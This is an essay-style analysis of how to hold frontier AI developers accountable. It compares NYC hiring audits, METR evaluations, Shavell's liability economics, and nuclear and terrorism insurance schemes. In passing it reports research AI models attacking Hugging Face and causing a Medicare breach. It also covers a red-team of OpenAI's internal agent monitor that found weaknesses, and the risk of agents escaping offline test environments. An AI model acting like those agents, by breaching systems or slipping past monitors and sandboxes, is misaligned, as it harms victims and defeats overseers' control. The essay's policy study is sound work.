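Publishing an audit can also lead to legal costs, because a bad result might help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination when the ratio is below that level. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't cover them.

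New York City did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints, which are a poor way to detect this breach because rejected applicants may not know that software was involved.

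Even a published audit may reveal little. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list data reliability as one of the law's problems. They work for an audit firm that built software for these audits, so they might gain from stricter requirements, but they know the audits well.

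Illinois requires frontier developers to have yearly audits, and it should be able to notice a missing audit more easily than New York can with hiring tools. The largest developers are well known, while New York has thousands of employers that may or may not use a hiring tool. A developer could still dispute which of its models an audit must cover, and a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face would be an obvious one to leave out.

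### Who had access and who had power

| Case | Who granted access | Who could publish | Who could impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Not METR; the EU's AI Office has separate powers |
| Research speed at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Not METR; Anthropic judged its own threshold |
| US and UK tests before release | The developer, by agreement | The institutes, within the terms agreed | Neither institute |
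| Medicare breach | Nobody; OpenAI notified the government | OpenAI and the Australian government | Australian authorities, if existing law applied |
| New York hiring audits | The employer | The employer, in a summary | The city, with fines from $500 |

From what has been published, private evaluators have had better access to AI companies than any public body. METR read AI agents' private reasoning and compared a company's confidential risk report with its public one. It used that access to correct the public's understanding, which amounts to enforcement if customers, investors or legislators respond. But in both cases, the developer decided whether to allow an investigation, what it would cover and how much the public could read.

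An invited evaluator may also be unable to check whether a company has fixed the problems the evaluator found. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents, and reported several weaknesses in October. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

New York City had the opposite problem. It could fine employers, but it let them decide whether the law applied to them and seldom checked their decisions. The audit requirement achieved little because no one with the power to enforce it knew which audits were missing.

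In aviation, the United States more deliberately separates the power to obtain evidence from the power to punish. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence without the airline's permission and publish what it finds, but it can't fine anyone. A similar body for AI could hire or borrow METR's staff. It could publish a harsh report without worrying about being invited back, and it could have asked OpenAI about June as well as July.

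## Preventing harm or penalising it afterwards

Air crash investigators start work after people have died. This is tolerable in aviation because one crash does limited damage and what investigators learn protects later passengers. An AI catastrophe might do more damage than anyone could repair or pay for, so a government has to decide which harms it can leave to penalties afterwards and which it must try to prevent.

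### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that matter in choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

If a company knows more about a danger than officials do, it can better judge which precautions to take, and liability leaves that choice to it. Courts also have an easier job than regulators because they act after harm has occurred, and the harm is evidence of danger. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an exposed live wire. Officials who don't know how likely anyone is to step on it can still make the owner pay when someone does. If officials know more than the company, they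 should instead step in before harm occurs.

Frontier developers plainly know more about their own models. But governments know more about some dangers, such as how to build a nuclear weapon, and an institute that tests several developers' models can compare them. A developer can also know its model well and still misjudge the risk, if its founders are as overconfident as Trout suggests in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

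The threat of a lawsuit deters a developer only if victims can work out whom to sue. When an AI agent steals a hospital's records, the hospital may never learn which model ran the agent. If only half of such cases reach court, the developer's expected damages fall by half.

In most areas of life, lawsuits cost less than regulation because courts deal only with the few dangerous acts that end in harm, while regulators have to check careful and careless people alike. Shavell guesses that penalising all the conduct that might cause ordinary accidents would mean at least a thousand times as many cases. According to *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, lawsuits may also be the cheaper way to deal with very unlikely harms, because making and enforcing rules is slow and expensive. These savings matter less for frontier AI, which has only about five leading developers. On the earlier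 staffing estimates, testing ten major models a year would take at most 167 people, who would cost about $42 million a year at $250,000 each.

Shavell uses this kind of analysis to explain why governments leave most accidents to lawsuits but regulate nuclear plants, food and drugs in advance. The explanation fits existing law quite well, but Shavell calls much of it conjectural and doesn't measure which approach prevents more harm.

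### A developer that can't pay

The most important factor for catastrophes is the company's ability to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed what happens when a company's assets are smaller than the harm it might cause.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. (Gabriel Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so this isn't an extreme figure.) The developer could halve the chance by spending $200 million a year. That would cut the expected harm from $1 billion a year to $500 million, leaving society $300 million a year better off. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so the precaution would save it an expected $25 million a year, which gives it no financial reason to spend the $200 million.

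Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, writes the cost that such a company tries to minimise as

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where x is what it spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, q is the chance that a victim sues, and min(h, y) is the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. If a lawsuit is certain, skipping the precaution costs the developer $50 million a year on average, and taking it costs $225 million. Because the assets are smaller than the harm, the size of the catastrophe drops out of the calculation. The developer would take no more care if it might do $10 trillion of harm.

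The problem doesn't depend on these invented probabilities. The developer can lose only a twentieth of the harm, so it will buy only precautions that save society at least twenty times what they cost. Richer companies have better incentives. The $200 million precaution would pay for itself if the developer had $400 billion to lose, and Alphabet's market value is higher than that. But a company that had just caused a catastrophe would be worth much less, and courts could collect only what was left.

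### Penalising the act instead of the harm

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, also asks when the law should step in. The 2003 chapter, which builds on that article, distinguishes three options. The law can prevent a dangerous act, penalise the act whether or not it hurts anyone, or step in only after harm occurs.

A penalty for skipping a precaution can be far smaller than damages for the resulting harm. If officials always noticed when the developer skipped its $200 million precaution, a yearly fine slightly above $200 million would make it comply. If they noticed half the time, the fine would have to exceed $400 million, and if they noticed one time in twenty, $4 billion. A developer worth $50 billion could pay any of these fines, so the threat of them would be credible.

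Existing fines are too small to make developers take expensive precautions. California's limit of $1 million per violation is far too small. Under the AI Act, a developer with a turnover of $5 billion could owe at most $150 million, so if a precaution cost more than that each year, the developer would save money by skipping it and paying the fine. Officials would have to keep the model off the market instead.

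Shavell favours outright prevention where penalties work badly and a barrier is cheap. A fence around a reservoir, for example, may cost less than catching the people who pollute it. For a frontier model, the barrier would be a rule against releasing it without approval. Such a rule would be most useful when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

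### Repairs to liability

Weil and others have suggested ways to make liability work even when a developer can't pay for all the harm. The table applies them to the same developer, assuming it has four equally rich competitors. A suggestion works only if the precaution saves the developer more than the $200 million it costs.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the developer | Yearly saving to others who could put pressure on it | Total |
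|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $25m | None | $25m |
| $20bn of compulsory insurance | $25m | $10m (insurers) | $35m |
| Liability shared by five developers | $25m | $100m (the other four) | $125m |
| $100bn government backstop | $25m | $50m (the government) | $75m |
| $10bn in damages for each near miss | $525m | None | $525m |

Compulsory insurance adds little because Trout thinks a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. The developer would need $350 billion of cover before the precaution was worth its cost. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and weaken care if they can't.

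Weil accepts that private insurers can't pay for the largest losses and relies on some precautions working against both large and small ones. Suppose the same $200 million precaution also halved a 4% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. It would then reduce expected losses by another $200 million a year and be worth buying. But the developer could pay for a $10 billion accident itself, so ordinary liability would already give it a reason to buy the precaution, as long as it judged the risk correctly.

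Near-miss damages work much better. Weil argues that when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe, courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, to make it pay for the risk it took. Suppose there are a hundred near misses for every catastrophe, so the developer has a 10% chance of a near miss each year, and the precaution halves that chance too. If courts award $10 billion for each near miss, which the developer could afford, the precaution saves it an average of $500 million a year, as much as it saves society.

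This depends on near misses being common. If there were only five for every catastrophe, the damages for each would have to be $200 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. American courts might also refuse to award that much. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victims' compensation would be constitutional, so a break-in that did $100 million of damage would probably support less than $1 billion in punitive damages.

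A court would also have to estimate how close the developer came to catastrophe, a judgement similar to the one that critics of regulation doubt officials can make. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it might have been less willing with $10 billion at stake. Near-miss damages would therefore need a duty to report incidents and a severe penalty for concealing them.

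Shared liability would make every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused. This wouldn't make the developer in the example any more careful, since it would lose everything either way. But its four competitors would together save $100 million a year if it took the precaution, so they would have a reason to inspect it or help pay for the precaution. Even so, all five together would save only $125 million. A careful developer could also go bankrupt because of a reckless competitor it had no power to stop.

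### How nuclear and terrorism insurance work

Weil's precedent for shared liability is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for American nuclear accidents. Owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* counts 95 reactors in the scheme, which makes this second layer worth about $15 billion. With the private insurance and a surcharge of up to 5%, the total can reach just over $16 billion. If the money runs out, Congress has to consider whether victims need more.

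The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* explains that the Act also caps the industry's liability at that total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the cap helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. A cap of $16 billion would be less than a third of what the developer in the illustration could pay by itself. If Congress copied it for AI, halving the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe would save the whole industry only about $8 million a year, so the developer would have even less reason to take the precaution than under ordinary liability.

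Price-Anderson is therefore better at compensating victims than at preventing the worst accidents. To prevent accidents, the United States also relies on a regulator that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is a precedent for a government backstop. Commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, which customers can decline, and the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses after an attack, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The Treasury then pays 80% of the rest if the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. The scheme has a limit of $100 billion a year, and Weil says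 Congress could set a different limit for AI.

The Act expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend it to 2034. Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026) reports that the bill would also raise the minimum loss for an event to qualify as an act of terrorism from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. Senators have offered their own version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

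Terrorism insurance is a loose comparison for AI. It protects businesses that terrorists attack and is not expected to deter the attackers, whereas a backstop for AI would pay for harm that the insured company had caused. In the illustration, the backstop would raise the amount victims could recover from $50 billion to $150 billion without increasing what the developer could lose.

A developer could even become less careful under a backstop if it expected the government to rescue the company as well as the victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this "charity hazard". If the developer expected to lose only $20 billion, the precaution would save it $10 million a year instead of $25 million. A government that offers a backstop should therefore require the precaution as a condition.

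### The case against acting early

A regulator that knows little can also cause harm. In Shavell's 1983 model, officials can't tell one company's risk from another's, so they set a single standard that is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Suppose a rule made every developer spend the $200 million, including one whose weaker models had only a 0.01% yearly chance of causing the catastrophe. Halving that chance would save society $50 million a year, so the rule would waste $150 million. With about five developers to study, officials could avoid much of this waste by setting different requirements for each, but only if they had enough expert staff.

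Blocking releases can have a bigger downside than penalising harm afterwards, because test results are sometimes wrong. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, officials would block nine of the ten dangerous ones and 99 safe ones. Blocking eleven safe models for each dangerous one would be well worth it if the danger was a $1 trillion catastrophe and each mistake delayed a useful product by a few months, but not if the danger was bad tax advice.

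An early rule can also lock in a bad standard. The AI Act's computing threshold, for example, may soon cover many harmless models. Liability doesn't set the required precautions in advance, so the standard can change as knowledge grows. A court in 2030 could judge a developer by what the industry knew in 2029. But courts learn from harm that has already happened, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

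Shavell thinks regulators have mostly dealt with their ignorance by making rules only about what they can judge with fair confidence. Fire codes require hotels to install sprinklers but usually don't limit how much wood they keep in the basement. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to protect model weights from theft, isolate dangerous tests from the internet and keep records that investigators can read, while leaving training methods to the developers.

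In the 1983 model, combining regulation with liability is usually best. Officials set a modest minimum standard for everyone, and liability makes the riskier companies do more. The exception is when companies would pay for so little of the harm they cause that liability doesn't push any of them beyond the minimum. Liability can therefore provide much of the deterrence against a $500 million fraud, but a rule meant to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe has to be strict enough to work without liability.

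### Which private bodies can stop a release?

None of the private enforcers listed earlier can stop a release by itself. A developer has to wait for an auditor's certificate or an insurer's cover only if the law requires it before release.

The nuclear and terrorism laws show the difference it makes when a business must have cover to operate. Under the U.S. Code (2018), the nuclear regulator must require the owners of large reactors to carry financial protection equal to the most liability insurance they can buy privately, and to join the shared scheme. An owner without that protection can't lawfully run the plant. Terrorism cover is optional, so a business that dislikes an insurer's terms can go without cover.

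An insurer with a veto over AI releases would still have too little reason to prevent the largest harms, because its own loss stops at the policy limit. Suppose Congress required the developer in the illustration to carry the $2 billion of cover that Trout recommends. The insurer would expect the catastrophe to cost it $2 million a year, so halving the risk would save it $1 million. It could profit from a modest premium and would have little reason to insist on a $200 million precaution. Officials would still have to decide whether the remaining $998 billion of possible harm was acceptable.

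Private people can ask a court for an injunction, an order that stops a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone. According to Shavell, injunctions suit dangers that people can recognise for themselves, such as vicious dogs and foul smells. Few outsiders could recognise a dangerous model inside a company, and a judge would want evidence. A whistleblower or an auditor might provide it, if the law protected them. Even then, the court would decide and the state would enforce the decision.

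### Models that never reach the public

A check before release cannot prevent harm that a model does earlier, either inside the company or after escaping from it. A ban on releasing uncertified models would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare breach, because both involved research models.

Such a ban could even increase the risk. If approval took three months, a developer could use the model for its own research during that time. METR found that AI was probably already speeding up that kind of work at Anthropic. The ban would protect the public from the dangers of release while the company used a possibly dangerous model to build the next one.

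Liability can apply to internal use. Once OpenAI confirmed its role, Hugging Face knew whom it could sue, and the annual insurance policies Weil proposes would cover a developer's whole operation. But a developer that can't pay for a catastrophe has the same weak incentive to prevent one whether the model is on sale or still in testing.

Prevention therefore has to start before training or a model's first internal use, as Amodei and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act propose. Requiring officials to approve every experiment would be like Shavell's example of putting a police officer beside every driver, which would be far too expensive. But the government could afford a version of this because there are only five companies. Fifty resident government evaluators would cost about $12.5 million a year, on the earlier estimate.

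Fifty people couldn't watch tens of thousands of agents. But Shavell notes that regulators save money by checking equipment more than behaviour, and by making some checks at random. An evaluator could try, without warning, to reach the internet from a test environment that should be offline. If the attempt succeeded, the government could fine the developer and halt the tests before an agent found the same way out.
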